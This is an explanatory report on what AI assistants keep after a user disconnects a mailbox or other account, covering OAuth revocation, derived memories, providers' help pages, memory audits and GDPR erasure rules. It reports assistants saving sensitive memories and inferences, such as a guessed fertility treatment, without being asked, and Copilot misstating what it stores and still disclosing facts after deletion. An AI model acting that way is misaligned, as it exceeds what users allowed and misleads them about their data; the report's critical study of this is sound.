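# What an AI assistant should do with remembered information after a user revokes access

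## What an assistant still holds after an account is disconnected

A connector lets an AI assistant read, and sometimes change, a user's account with another service, such as a mailbox, calendar or file store. The user can usually revoke this access in the assistant's settings. The assistant can then read nothing new from the account, but revocation by itself doesn't delete what the assistant has already read. According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, disconnecting an app leaves chats, saved files and remembered information in place.

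An assistant that has had access to someone's mail for a month has usually written a good deal about it in answers, notes for later use and documents the user asked for. Whether it should keep this material after the account is disconnected is partly a legal question and partly an engineering one. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) mapped 435 works related to AI systems that carry information from one session to the next, and found more work on accumulating and retrieving that information than on governing it or giving it up.

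### How a connector works

To the user, connecting an account looks like an ordinary sign-in. OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* lists the steps: choose the app, sign in to the outside service, review the permissions, and approve them.

To connect an account, the assistant's software obtains a credential. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* specification (2026), part of an open standard for linking assistants to outside services, describes the full exchange. The software first requests data without a credential, and the service rejects the request and directs the software to the server that can grant permission. The software opens that server's page in the user's browser. Once the user approves, the server sends back a code, which the software trades for an access token, a string of characters that represents the user's permission. Every later request for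 an email or a file must include the token, and the service checks it each time. The token's scope limits what the software can do with it. With the scope "files:read", the software can open files but not alter them, so if the user then asks for an edit, it must request wider permission.

The server may also issue a refresh token, which the software can use to get new access tokens as the old ones expire. The user doesn't have to be present for this, so an assistant can check their mailbox every morning while they sleep.

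*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) is an internet standard for revoking the tokens that give software access to an account. The software sends the token to the authorization server, which invalidates it immediately and, depending on its policy, invalidates related tokens too. The change can take longer to reach some servers. If a server can't revoke access tokens, one already issued keeps working until it expires, even though its refresh token has been invalidated. The standard doesn't cover content that was already retrieved, so a mail service that follows it will refuse the assistant's next request, but the emails the assistant fetched last week stay wherever the assistant's provider stored them.

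How much the provider holds by then depends on how the connector reads the account. Some connectors fetch on request, retrieving only the few items relevant to the user's question. Others index in advance, copying an account or a set of folders into a searchable store on the provider's side and keeping it in step with the original. Mistral AI's *Do you store my Connectors data on your servers?* explains that the French company uses both methods. Its assistant reads Gmail and Google Calendar live, but indexes Google Drive and SharePoint for business customers, and a deletion at the source typically reaches the index within ten minutes. An index is a large copy but easy to find, and Mistral deletes it when an administrator switches the connector off. Live fetching has recently become more common. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) record in the 16 October entry that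 the company had retired the indexing connectors managed by workspace administrators in favour of real-time access.

Live fetching leaves less data behind, but some still remains in conversations. Mistral AI promises to keep no permanent copy "beyond the conversation context", and users generally keep their conversations.

A language model has no memory of its own from one reply to the next. Before each reply, the surrounding software assembles a text for the model to read, called the context, from the user's latest message, standing instructions, earlier messages and any items just fetched from a connected account. Contexts have a maximum length, and years of correspondence will not fit, so assistants with long memories keep past material in an external store and add the relevant pieces to the context when they are needed to answer a question.

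Information can remain available to an assistant after its source is gone if later text repeats it. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, Ohrimenko (2026) gave a small model only the five most recent messages of a conversation. The user had said where they lived in the first message. By the eighth, the first message was no longer in the model's context, but the reply still contained the location because the context included the fourth message, which the model had written when the first was still available. Similarly, the contents of an email fetched once can keep turning up for as long as later text that drew on it survives, even if the assistant never opens the email again.

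### Where the text settles

Suppose that a user called Maya connects her mail and disconnects it a month later. During that month a clinic emails her about an appointment on a Tuesday morning. By the time she disconnects, these items exist:

| Label | Item | Written from |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | The clinic's email | Source record, in Maya's mailbox |
| C1 | A chat answer that quotes the appointment | E1 |
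| M1 | A saved memory that Maya has clinic visits on Tuesdays | C1 |
| S1 | A line about Tuesday mornings in the memory summary | M1 and U1 |
| I1 | An inference that Maya is having fertility treatment | E1 |
| D1 | A letter to her employer, saved as a file | C1 |
| T1 | A daily task that checks her mail | No record; it is an instruction |
| U1 | Maya's message that she is off on Tuesday mornings | No record; Maya typed it herself |

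E1 is a source record, the original item in the connected account. C1, M1, S1, I1 and D1 are derived records, which the assistant wrote while it could see E1 or something that came from E1. Disconnecting does not affect the email in Maya's mailbox. The provider may also have its own copy of the text, and the label E1 covers that copy too. An indexing connector would have put the copy in the index before Maya asked anything. Her mail connector fetches on request, so any copy is in the conversation where the assistant looked up the email.

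C1 is also in that conversation. It is now part of Maya's chat history, and the rules for chats determine how long it is kept. OpenAI states on its page about Google apps that app data retained in a conversation follows the company's ordinary policy on deleting chats.

M1 is a saved memory, a single fact that the assistant stores for use in later conversations. Maya may well never have asked the assistant to save it. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 memory entries from the ChatGPT histories of 80 volunteers and found that users had asked for only 4% of them. ChatGPT had created the rest unprompted. About 28% of the entries contained personal data as European law defines it, and 7% contained data in specially protected categories, most often health. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, did a similar audit of 7,051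 entries from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found that users had explicitly requested fewer than 5%.

Zaman and Hoque also report health information in 41% of entries, but over three fifths of those entries were mainly details such as age or occupation, which the classifier treated as background to a medical question. It filed 260 entries, just under 4% of the total, under symptoms or stigmatised conditions. Both teams identified requests by words like "remember" and "save", so a request in unusual phrasing would have counted as unprompted. Both also studied ChatGPT's older memory system, through entries that followed something the user had typed. The studies are good evidence that assistants save sensitive facts without being asked, but only indirect evidence of how often those facts come from a connected mailbox.

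The newer design adds a memory summary, a running description of the user that the assistant rewrites from many sources. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that works across many conversations and updates the summary over time, so that a line about an upcoming trip to Singapore eventually describes a past one. This rewriting makes it hard to see where information came from. S1 mentions Tuesday mornings but not the clinic. It is based partly on M1, which derives from the email, and partly on U1, which Maya typed herself and which would support much the same line without the email. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that connected apps such as Gmail can feed memory, and that the summary users can inspect may omit details and sources.

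I1 is the item Maya would probably mind most. It is an inference, a derived record that states something its source never said outright. The clinic's email never mentions fertility treatment. Inferences also tend to become more definite once stored. Zaman and Hoque found that passing complaints turned into standing descriptions. A query about a cough, for instance, became a note that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough". Dash and colleagues judged 84% of their memory entries to be directly grounded in what the user had said, so about one in six were not. Inferences can also be hard to find. A search of the store for "appointment" or "Tuesday" would find M1 but could easily miss I1.

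D1 is no longer in the memory system. It is an ordinary document, stored in a file library or on Maya's own computer, and she may already have sent it.

T1 is a standing instruction that contains nothing about the clinic, and it has nothing to read once the mail connection is gone. It still belongs in the table because disconnecting an account does not delete the task, which may start again if Maya reconnects her mail for another reason. Ding and colleagues count triggers and credentials, along with memories in the usual sense, as part of what an assistant retains. They warn that a cached credential can keep granting access long after the user meant it to end.

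Other copies are stored where Maya cannot see them. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* states that activity records in some workplace and university accounts can include both the request ChatGPT sent to an app and information from the response, and that how long these records last depends partly on the workspace's settings and on anything the organisation has exported. A database backup made before a deletion also still contains the deleted information.

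The last place is training data, the text from which a provider builds its next model. OpenAI says that it does not train its general models on data taken directly from connected Google apps, or on data derived from it. It makes exceptions for conversations that users submit as feedback, material they paste or upload by hand, and data included in ChatGPT's response. C1 is a response that includes such data. If Maya's mailbox is a Gmail account and she has left the "Improve the model for everyone" setting on, her appointment could reach a training set through the answer that quoted it, but not through the email itself.

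### Four different acts

People use "disconnect", "forget" and "delete" almost interchangeably to refer to at least four separate acts, and a user can do one while believing she has done another.

The disconnect button ends the assistant's access to the account. The token stops working, T1 has no mail to check, and the assistant receives no further email, but all five derived records remain.

Ending use means the assistant keeps a record but stops drawing on it. ChatGPT's memory page has an option labelled "Don't mention this again", which OpenAI says reduces future references to a piece of information but leaves its source in place. An engineer can apply a stricter version, usually called soft deletion, by marking a record invalid so that the software never puts it into the context again. The record still stays in the store. Ohrimenko accepts this as a form of deletion, which is reasonable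 given her aim of keeping the information away from the model. Soft deletion is probably enough for Maya if she fears that the assistant will bring up the clinic while a colleague is looking at her screen. It does not protect her in a data breach, because anyone who can open the database can still read M1.

Deletion removes the record, so that neither the assistant nor the provider can read it, but it has to be done separately in each store. Deleting the chat that contains C1 does not necessarily delete M1, and deleting M1 leaves C1 in the chat history. Deleted information can also be recreated from what remains. OpenAI notes that when a user turns memory off and later back on, ChatGPT may build new remembered information from the remaining chats. So if Maya deletes M1 and keeps C1, something very like M1 may come back. Access also has to end first for a deletion to last, because if she deletes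 both but forgets to disconnect her mail, the assistant could fetch E1 again the next time she asks about her week, and store the same information again in the chat and in memory.

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been in its training. Ohrimenko distinguishes this from clearing memory because a conversation doesn't change the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. Messages are stored separately and reach the model only through the context. M1 therefore calls for ordinary deletion, even though it may feel to Maya like something the assistant "knows". Unlearning is needed only if a provider trained a model on data that included C1. In that case, the model's parameters will stay the same even if Maya deletes the chat, the memory and the file.

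## What current assistants say happens on disconnection

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI all publish help pages about connecting accounts to their assistants, but none of the companies promises to delete Maya's chats, memories or files when she disconnects her mail. She has to find and delete them herself, and Mistral tells users in her position that there is nothing to delete.

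Providers revise these pages often and seldom date them. OpenAI's page on app data dates from about 28 August 2026 and its memory page from about 21 October. Mistral AI's *What happens to my data if I disconnect a Connector?* dates from October 2025 or earlier. Mistral AI's *How can I control or delete data connected to third-party tools?*, Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps* and Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* are undated. Microsoft has a privacy page for the Copilot app it released on 18 August 2026, but its page on connectors is undated and appears to be older. Journalists reported two recent changes, so their dates are firmer. Anthropic changed Claude's memory on 25 August 2026, and Google began rolling out a Memory summary for Gemini around 10 November.

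| Assistant and page dates | What disconnecting stops | What stays | How long deletion takes | Training on connected data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT. OpenAI on apps, about 28 August 2026; OpenAI on memory, about 21 October 2026 | New access through that account, including monitoring of a Gmail inbox | Chats, saved files, memory summary, saved memories | Chats: within 30 days, with exceptions. Logs of deleted memories: up to 30 days | None on Google data or its derivations, except feedback, pasted or uploaded material, and ChatGPT's own responses |
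| Gemini. Google, undated | Further use of that app's data in personalised answers | Everything in Gemini Apps Activity, including chats | Out of view first, then out of Google's systems. Without action by the user, 18 months by default | On summaries, excerpts and inferences, if Keep Activity is on |
| Claude. Anthropic, undated | Not explained; disconnecting appears only as a repair step | Retrieved data, for as long as its chat exists. No mention of saved memory | No stated period | None on connector data, except pasted text and Claude's responses if the user allows training on chats |
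| Copilot. Microsoft on connectors, undated; Microsoft on privacy, August 2026 or later | Not explained; the user can switch each connector off | Answers that contain the data. No mention of memories made from it | No stated period. An older page gives 18 months for chats the user leaves alone | None on data from connected services |
| Mistral's le Chat. Mistral AI, October 2025 or earlier; Mistral AI, undated | All later requests to the service | Chats, and an organisation's index unless an administrator disconnects it | Index "scheduled" for deletion, with no stated period | No separate rule for connectors; users can opt out of training where that option exists |

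### Where there is supposedly nothing to delete

Mistral says its Gmail connector reads messages only when handling a request and never keeps a persistent copy, so after disconnection "there is no data to delete". That is true of an index but not of C1, the chat answer that quotes Maya's appointment, which is still in her history after she disconnects. On another page, Mistral says more narrowly that there is "no Connector index to delete", and lists deleting conversations as a separate control. The narrower wording is accurate, but the broad claim is on the page whose title is almost exactly the question Maya would type into a search engine.

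Microsoft describes a similar design without the mistake. It says Copilot keeps no separate copy of the connected data, but responses containing that data stay in the conversation history until the user deletes the conversation. Anthropic says it does store the retrieved data on its servers, along with the chat that used it, and that deleting the chat deletes both. Maya could follow that rule without knowing how connectors work, but Anthropic's page doesn't mention memories that Claude may have saved from the same conversation.

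An organisation's shared index follows different rules, because one employee's disconnection shouldn't remove an index that colleagues still use. At Mistral, an employee who disconnects loses access, but the index stays until an administrator disconnects the service for everyone. OpenAI similarly warned on its August page that workspace-managed syncing could continue for other authorised users after one person disconnected.

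### Memories and summaries

Claude's memory change in August made the missing statement about saved memory more important. TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* (2026) reports that Claude now saves individual memory topics during a conversation instead of relying on summaries written afterwards. Claude also shares these topics between ordinary chats and Cowork, Anthropic's product for longer work tasks. Something Claude learned from Maya's mail during a Cowork task could therefore appear in an unrelated chat. The feature is on by default for consumer accounts, and users cannot keep the two products' memories separate while it is on.

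When a user switches memory off, Claude lets them either pause or reset it. Pausing keeps the stored memories but stops Claude from using them or adding more. Resetting permanently deletes them, including those attached to projects. Users can also delete single topics. These options fit the distinction between ending use and deletion well, and Maya would probably understand them. But they are in the memory settings, and she would have to realize that she might still need to go there after disconnecting her mail.

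Claude also leaves sensitive topics, including health, out of memory unless the user opts in. If this works as Anthropic intends, I1, the inference about fertility treatment, should never become a saved memory. A health filter would not catch S1, the line about Tuesday mornings.

Some evidence suggests that an email's wording can lead an assistant to store details it would otherwise leave out. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) audited the memory of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika, using invented people with 83 personal attributes. In ordinary conversation, Claude stored none of the identifiers, such as legal names and phone numbers. When the researchers pasted in text containing phrases like "remember", it stored half of them. Emails from clinics often contain similar wording, such as a request to remember to bring something. The tests ran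 in June and July 2026, before the August change, and used pasted text rather than a connected mailbox, so they show a plausible weakness, not how Claude handles Maya's email today.

Gemini's new Memory summary is the largest recent improvement in what users can inspect. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a page that sorts remembered details into categories such as work, relationships and interests. Users can edit or remove the details and view a history of changes. Google officially limits the feature to adult subscribers in the United States, but Keverenge found it working on a free account elsewhere.

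Reports differ on what goes into Gemini's memory summary. Davies (2026), in *Google is upgrading Gemini with Memory summary*, calls it a snapshot of what Gemini remembers from conversations. Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, writes that it also includes information from connected apps. Ellis's version is more likely, since Google states that it uses data from connected apps to create "personal insights" about users and the people in their lives. If so, the summary could hold a detail from a clinic's email that never appeared in any chat, and deleting chats might not remove it. Google's passage on disconnecting covers Gemini Apps Activity, the log that holds a user's chats, but not what happens to the insights.

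Ellis told Gemini to remember that there were two cats at home, then typed an instruction to remove the fact. Gemini could no longer answer how many cats there were, but it could still report that Ellis had changed something in the summary about cats. This was one informal test with a harmless fact. If the fact were I1, a remaining note that Maya had removed something about fertility would reveal most of what she wanted deleted.

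Microsoft's pages conflict on what happens when a user turns memory off. In a privacy FAQ for the earlier Copilot app, Microsoft wrote that turning off personalisation would make Copilot forget its memories of the user's conversations. For the app released in August, Microsoft states that turning off memory does not automatically delete saved memories, and that the user must also choose "Delete all memories". A user who relies on the earlier FAQ and only turns memory off in the new app would leave the saved memories in storage.

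According to the same FAQ, Copilot "does not remember demographic or other sensitive data". But in the weeks before the new app arrived, the audit found that Copilot stored surgery dates and sexual preferences when pasted text contained a memory cue. It also revealed names, family details and domestic partnerships even after the researchers had deleted everything they could.

### The answer can go where the email cannot

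All the providers except Mistral have a specific rule about training on connected data, and these rules generally protect the mailbox better than the text an assistant writes from it. Anthropic does not train on Gmail data that Claude retrieves, but if a consumer has allowed training on chats, it may use Claude's responses, including those with specific information from the connector. OpenAI has a similar exception for ChatGPT's responses, so C1 could enter a training set under either policy.

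Google's rule is broader. Google does not train generative models directly on a user's Gmail inbox, but Gemini may answer a prompt using summaries, excerpts and inferences drawn from relevant emails, and Google trains on those when the Keep Activity setting is on. Google says that when an email is brief or especially relevant, "the summary may just be the email or file". A clinic's appointment notice is very short, so in Gemini both the full text of E1 and the inference I1 could become training data.

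Microsoft promises not to train Copilot on data from connected services and states no exception, so its promise appears to be the strongest of the five. It is less clear how the promise applies to a Copilot answer that repeats such data. According to the older FAQ, Microsoft trains on users' conversations with Copilot by default, after removing names, addresses and other identifying details. It excludes "email contents", but a Copilot answer that repeats an email, such as C1, is both conversation and email contents. The FAQ does not specify which rule applies.

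The opt-outs mostly apply to future data. Google lets users control whether their future Gemini activity is used to improve its AI, and Microsoft's opt-out excludes future conversations. When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI schedules it for permanent removal within 30 days, unless the company has already de-identified the chat and separated it from the user, or must keep it for security or legal reasons. A de-identified copy of C1 made before Maya deleted the chat would therefore remain.

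### What Maya would have to do

In ChatGPT, Maya's cleanup would run roughly as follows, going by OpenAI's pages on apps and memory:

1. Disconnect Gmail, so that the assistant cannot fetch the clinic's email, E1, again.
2. Delete the daily task, T1.
3. Delete every chat that mentions the appointment, including archived ones. This removes C1 and any copy of E1 stored with it.
4. Open Settings, then Personalization, then Memory. Delete M1 from the saved memories, and delete S1 and I1 from the memory summary if they appear there. "Don't mention this again" isn't enough, because it leaves the source in place.
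5. Delete the letter, D1, from the file library and from her own computer.
6. Look at the memory summary again later, since OpenAI warns that deletions and memory updates take time to work through its systems.

The third step is harder than it sounds because Maya may not know which chat to look for. OpenAI advises users to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they "first shared" the information, but Maya never shared the appointment. ChatGPT found it in her email, possibly while answering a question about something else. A feature called Sources, which appears below some responses, can list the past chat, saved memory or email behind them. But she would first have to get ChatGPT to use the information in a response, and OpenAI cautions that Sources may not show everything that shaped it.

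The fourth step may miss I1. OpenAI acknowledges that the summary can omit details that are "unsuitable for the summary" or that come from sources it does not display individually. A guess about fertility treatment could easily be unsuitable for display and still influence a reply. If Maya suspects that ChatGPT holds such a guess, her only remaining options are broad ones. Where her settings include "Reference chat history", turning it off schedules everything ChatGPT has remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days. That would probably delete an inference drawn from a chat, but it would also delete what ChatGPT had learned from things she typed herself, such as U1, her message about having Tuesday mornings off.

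In Gemini, older instructions from Google give two steps for removing something that Gemini knows from a connected app, and explain why one is not enough. If the user only disconnects the app, Gemini may still use the information from a past chat. If she only deletes the chats, Gemini may find the information in the app again. That is the clearest explanation any of the five gives. For Maya's full list, she would now need more than two steps:

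1. Disconnect Google Workspace under Connected Apps. Gmail has no switch of its own there, so she also loses Gemini's access to her calendar and Drive.
2. Delete every chat containing the appointment, either from her recent chats or from Gemini Apps Activity. This deals with C1 and the text of E1 quoted in it.
3. Open Memory summary and remove anything that corresponds to M1, S1 or I1.
4. Delete T1 and D1 separately. Deleting Gemini activity does not delete data in other Google services, so a letter saved to Drive would remain there.

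If Maya deletes only the clinic's email from Gmail, her Gemini chats won't change. Google also warns that Gemini may take days to reflect a deletion in a connected app.

The third step also depends on a setting Maya might want to turn off. According to Google's support page, as Keverenge reports it, Memory summary works only while Keep Activity is on. Keep Activity also lets Google train on Gemini activity. If Maya turns it off to protect her data, she may lose the page that shows what Gemini has remembered about her. She should therefore edit the summary before changing the setting, but nobody should expect her to work that out from the help pages.

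### What users cannot see

Both sets of steps depend on Maya being able to find what the assistant has stored. Jarin and colleagues measured how much a user can find by looking for the same facts in three ways. They read the memory page in the product's settings, asked the assistant generally what it remembered, and then asked about each fact specifically. The table gives the share of the 83 attributes that each method revealed after ordinary conversation with saved memory on.

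| Assistant | Memory page | General question | Specific questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 31% | 71% |
| Gemini | 0% | 17% | 30% |
| Copilot | 0% | 18% | 35% |
| Claude | 25% | 6% | 25% |

OpenAI suggests asking ChatGPT what it remembers as one way to review its memory. In this test, that general question revealed less than half of what specific questions did. Maya could ask specific questions herself, but only about things she already suspects it remembers. She probably wouldn't think to ask whether ChatGPT remembers her as having fertility treatment.

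Some of these figures are dated. Gemini had no Memory summary during the tests, and both Copilot and Claude have changed since. All the facts came from typed or pasted text, so the audit doesn't measure how much an assistant stores from connected mail. The gap for ChatGPT is unlikely to have disappeared, because it was large and fits OpenAI's description of the summary as incomplete.

Jarin and colleagues also deleted everything and asked the specific questions again. The share of replies that disclosed the right fact fell from 10.3% with saved memory intact to zero for Gemini, from 10.1% to 0.6% for Claude, and only from 35.0% to 26.7% for ChatGPT. Lucky guesses probably don't explain much of ChatGPT's remaining correct disclosures, since the researchers chose unusual values for the facts and Gemini got none right after the deletion. Delayed deletion might explain more, because the whole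 study took two months and OpenAI allows itself 30 days to finish some deletions.

Copilot's results are harder to interpret. After ordinary conversation, deletion reduced its disclosures only from 24.8% to 23.8%, but in accounts where the researchers had pasted in memory cues, it reduced them from 33.3% to 1.9%. The same control should not produce such different results, but the study used only two invented people, so one failed deletion could account for much of the difference. The audit gives good reason to doubt that a delete button always works immediately, but it is weak evidence for ranking the products by how well they delete.

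Even with a complete list of memories, Maya would still have to work out which ones came from her mail. In a June 2026 survey, Ding and colleagues compared public documentation for several assistants, including ChatGPT, Copilot and the programming tool Claude Code. They found that providers commonly let users view, edit and switch off memory, but rarely show where a memory came from or which permissions were in force when the assistant wrote it. The public controls also offered little visible support for deleting information across chats, memories, files and connected apps. The survey did not test what the products do internally, so some providers may track origins without showing them. Gemini's Memory summary, which arrived later, makes memories easier to read and edit, but neither Keverenge nor Ellis describes a way to filter it by connected app, which Maya would need after disconnecting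 one.

Maya probably wouldn't learn any of this while disconnecting, because the important statements are on help pages, often several links away from the button. Anthropic mentions a confirmation message when a user disconnects a Google account, but doesn't describe what it contains. Google tells users to follow whatever appears on screen. OpenAI mentions a warning to administrators that removing an index may permanently delete its contents. Users like Maya instead need a warning that the contents will stay. A short notice beside the disconnect button, with links to the affected chats and memories, would be more useful to her than a better help page.

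The fullest disclosure, Anthropic's *Data lifecycle and deletion*, is written for workplace administrators and covers Claude Tag, a test version of Claude that works inside the messaging service Slack. It lists what Anthropic deletes and whether Claude keeps responding after each of around twenty actions, such as removing Claude from a channel or deactivating an employee's account. If an administrator disconnects the whole workspace, Anthropic deletes its transcripts and memory, though reconnecting within a few minutes can cancel the deletion. If an employee presses Disconnect, Anthropic revokes the access tokens but keeps the employee's earlier private conversations with Claude and Claude's notes from them. If someone tells Claude to forget a single note, Claude can no longer read it, but earlier versions of the memory file remain in storage until an administrator deletes the channel's or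 workspace's data.

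## What data-protection law requires when consent is withdrawn

How much of this material a provider may lawfully keep depends first on where Maya lives. If she lives in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies. The assistant's provider is then normally the controller, the party that decides why and how to process personal data and is responsible for that processing. If Maya used the assistant through her job, her employer would usually be the controller, and the provider would follow the employer's instructions.

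The GDPR's rules on withdrawal and erasure, none of which is specific to connectors, depend on the legal basis for the processing, which the provider should have chosen before Maya connected anything. Two providers could therefore hold identical copies of her clinic's email and have different obligations to her when she disconnects.

### Whether consent was the legal basis

Article 6 permits processing on six grounds, three of which could plausibly cover a connected mailbox. Maya may have consented, the processing may be necessary for a contract with her, or the provider may have a legitimate interest that her interests don't outweigh. Europe's national regulators agree on common positions through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). Its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) tell controllers to choose a legal basis before they start processing, and treat consent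 as the wrong choice for data that a contract actually requires.

Clicking "Allow" lets the software fetch Maya's mail, but it doesn't settle which legal basis applies. The provider can treat her click as an instruction under its contract with her, which is different from consent under the GDPR. European regulators have accepted that distinction for apps that read people's bank accounts. Payments law requires the customer's "explicit consent" to the access, which the EDPB's 2020 guidelines on payment services treat as a contractual agreement. OpenAI's European privacy policy names contract as the basis for providing its services. A provider that relies on contract could argue that Maya didn't withdraw consent by disconnecting, because it had never relied on her consent.

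*Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) limits that argument. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that contract justifies only processing that is "objectively indispensable" to the service, and doubted that a social network needed to personalise content to provide its service. Fetching E1 because Maya asked about her week would pass that test, but saving M1 unprompted for later conversations probably wouldn't, since the assistant can answer her questions without it. A provider might reply that memory is part of the product, and the Court has not ruled on that.

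The clinic's email raises a further problem because it concerns her health. Article 9 prohibits processing health data unless one of a few exceptions applies, and neither contract nor legitimate interests is among them. Explicit consent is the exception that best fits a consumer assistant. The CJEU reads "health data" widely. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that an online order for pharmacy-only medicine counts, even if the customer needs no prescription and may be buying for someone else. An appointment at a clinic almost certainly counts too. Most mailboxes contain at least one sensitive item, and the Court held in the Meta case that one is enough to bring a whole dataset under the prohibition if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data in bulk and can't separate them.

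So even a provider that relies on contract for Maya's ordinary mail probably needs her explicit consent for E1. Providers have a respectable counter-argument in *GC and Others* (2019), where the CJEU accepted that a search engine can't check every page for sensitive data in advance, and applied the prohibition only once someone had asked it to remove a link. An assistant likewise can't tell what an email contains before fetching it, but it has read the email by the time it writes M1.

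### What withdrawal stops

Under Article 7(3), Maya can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. Her withdrawal doesn't make the provider's earlier processing unlawful, including reading her mail during the connected month and drafting the letter to her employer. But the GDPR counts storage as processing, so keeping M1 after the withdrawal needs its own legal basis, even if writing it was lawful.

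The provider can't look for that basis after consent is withdrawn. The EDPB's guidelines forbid a controller to switch silently from withdrawn consent to another ground. They accept that a controller may use the same data for several purposes on different grounds, in which case the withdrawal ends only the purposes that depended on consent. According to Aphaia's summary of the guidelines, the controller must delete the data unless another purpose justifies keeping it. A provider that told Maya from the start that it stores chat history under its contract has a fair argument for keeping C1, at least under Article 6. The argument is much weaker if the provider first thinks of the contract after she disconnects.

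The requirement that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it poses a problem for current products. Connecting an app to ChatGPT takes four steps in a row, whereas Maya's cleanup takes about six, in several parts of the product. If consent was the basis for those records, withdrawing it does not seem as easy as giving it. A provider could answer that clicking "disconnect" withdraws permission only for future access, but whether that is right depends on what a user reasonably means by the click.

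### What the provider must erase, and whom it must tell

Article 17(1)(b) requires erasure "without undue delay" once someone withdraws consent and no other legal ground remains. It covers both ordinary consent and the explicit consent required for health data. A provider that relied on contract may still have to erase the data, because Article 17(1)(a) applies when data is no longer necessary for its original purpose. If the provider copied E1 so that the assistant could answer questions about Maya's mail, that purpose ends when she disconnects.

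If the provider relied on legitimate interests instead of consent, Maya would have to object under Article 21, and the provider would then have to stop unless it had compelling reasons to continue. Disconnecting an account may not count as an objection, so she might also have to write to the provider.

Controllers can have to erase data under Article 17 even if nobody has asked them to. The CJEU held this in a 2024 case about the Újpest district of Budapest, and also held that a regulator can order the erasure of unlawfully processed data without such a request. Article 17(3) makes exceptions for free expression, legal obligations, public health, archives and research, and legal claims, but a provider can't keep data merely because it makes the assistant more helpful.

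The leading ruling on withdrawn consent, the CJEU's *Proximus NV v Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit* (2022), concerned telephone directories. A customer of the phone company Telenet asked Proximus, a directory publisher, to leave out his contact details. Proximus changed a code in its database so that his entry would no longer appear. Telenet then sent Proximus a new subscriber list that did not reflect his request, and the list overwrote the change. The Belgian regulator fined Proximus €20,000.

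The CJEU treated the man's request as both a withdrawal of consent and a request for erasure. It held that Proximus had to notify the company that had supplied his data and the other publishers to which Proximus had passed it. Since all of them relied on the same consent, he needed to contact only one. The Court reasoned that withdrawing consent would otherwise be harder than giving it.

An assistant could repeat Proximus's mistake with no other company involved, because it can rebuild M1 from C1 much as Telenet's list restored the directory entry. The ruling also weakens the case for making Maya search several menus. The man in *Proximus* didn't have to contact each company that relied on his one consent, so it would be odd if Maya had to search each database within a single company.

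The Proximus ruling gives little support to a provider that marks M1 invalid and keeps the text. Proximus argued that it had only corrected an entry, and the Court replied that the request was still one for erasure, even though Proximus had responded by changing a code. The Court did not decide that changing a code always counts as erasure.

Article 19 requires the provider to tell everyone who received the data about its erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If the assistant had sent Maya's appointment to a travel app, the provider would have to tell the app's operator. It wouldn't have to tell her mail company to delete E1, because the company stores that email under its own arrangement with her. The position is less clear if Maya revokes access from her Google account and never opens the assistant's settings. Google and the provider may not be relying on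 a single consent in the way the directory publishers were. Still, the provider can see that its token has stopped working, and it is safer to treat this as a withdrawal.

Regulators have started to apply these duties to AI agents. In its February 2026 guide, *Agentic artificial intelligence*, the Spanish data-protection authority (AEPD) expects an agent's memory to be designed so that it can technically support people's rights. It recommends tracing where each piece of data came from and who transformed it, when and for what purpose, partly so that controllers can manage consent. In Maya's case, the provider should be able to show that M1 came from C1 and that C1 came from E1. The guide also distinguishes switching off stored memory from prompting the agent to disregard it.

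The AEPD describes its guide as introductory and presents many of its measures as options, so a provider that ignored one wouldn't automatically break the law. The January 2026 report from the UK regulator, the ICO, is even more tentative and uses scenarios to explore how agents might develop over the next two to five years. It also identifies the risk that matters most here, which is that a personal assistant may gather a great deal of information about someone in one place. WiredGov's *New ICO 'Tech Futures' report on agentic AI* calls this "data concentration".

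### Whether inferences are personal data

In Europe, I1 is almost certainly Maya's personal data, even if it is wrong. The main authority is *Nowak*, a 2017 case about a trainee accountant in Ireland who failed an exam and asked to see his script. The CJEU held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. The term covers opinions and assessments as well as facts, if they relate to a person through their content, purpose or effect. I1 is an assessment of Maya, and the assistant might use it to decide how to respond to her.

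An older ruling, *YS and Others* (2014), supports the opposite view. The CJEU held that an official's legal analysis of a residence permit application was not itself personal data, although the facts about the applicant were. A provider might compare an assistant's reasoning to that analysis, but the comparison would be weak for I1, which is a statement about Maya's body and plans and does not apply a general rule to her case.

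Later rulings have mostly strengthened the protection. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, the CJEU held that data from which someone's sexual orientation could be deduced, such as the name of their spouse or partner, belongs to the specially protected categories. By the same reasoning, a clinic's name is sensitive if someone could deduce fertility treatment from it, even if the email never mentions the treatment. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court confirmed that a personal opinion relates to the person who holds it. It also held that data with the names replaced by codes isn't necessarily personal data for every organisation that receives it. A provider can't rely on the second point while it stores I1 under Maya's account.

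This matters for finding inferences as well as erasing them. Article 15 lets Maya ask for a copy of her personal data, with no exception for material the provider considers unsuitable for a memory summary. If she suspects that ChatGPT has guessed at fertility treatment, a formal access request gives her a stronger claim to see the guess than the memory page does. Her request will still fail if the provider cannot find I1.

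### A model trained on the answer

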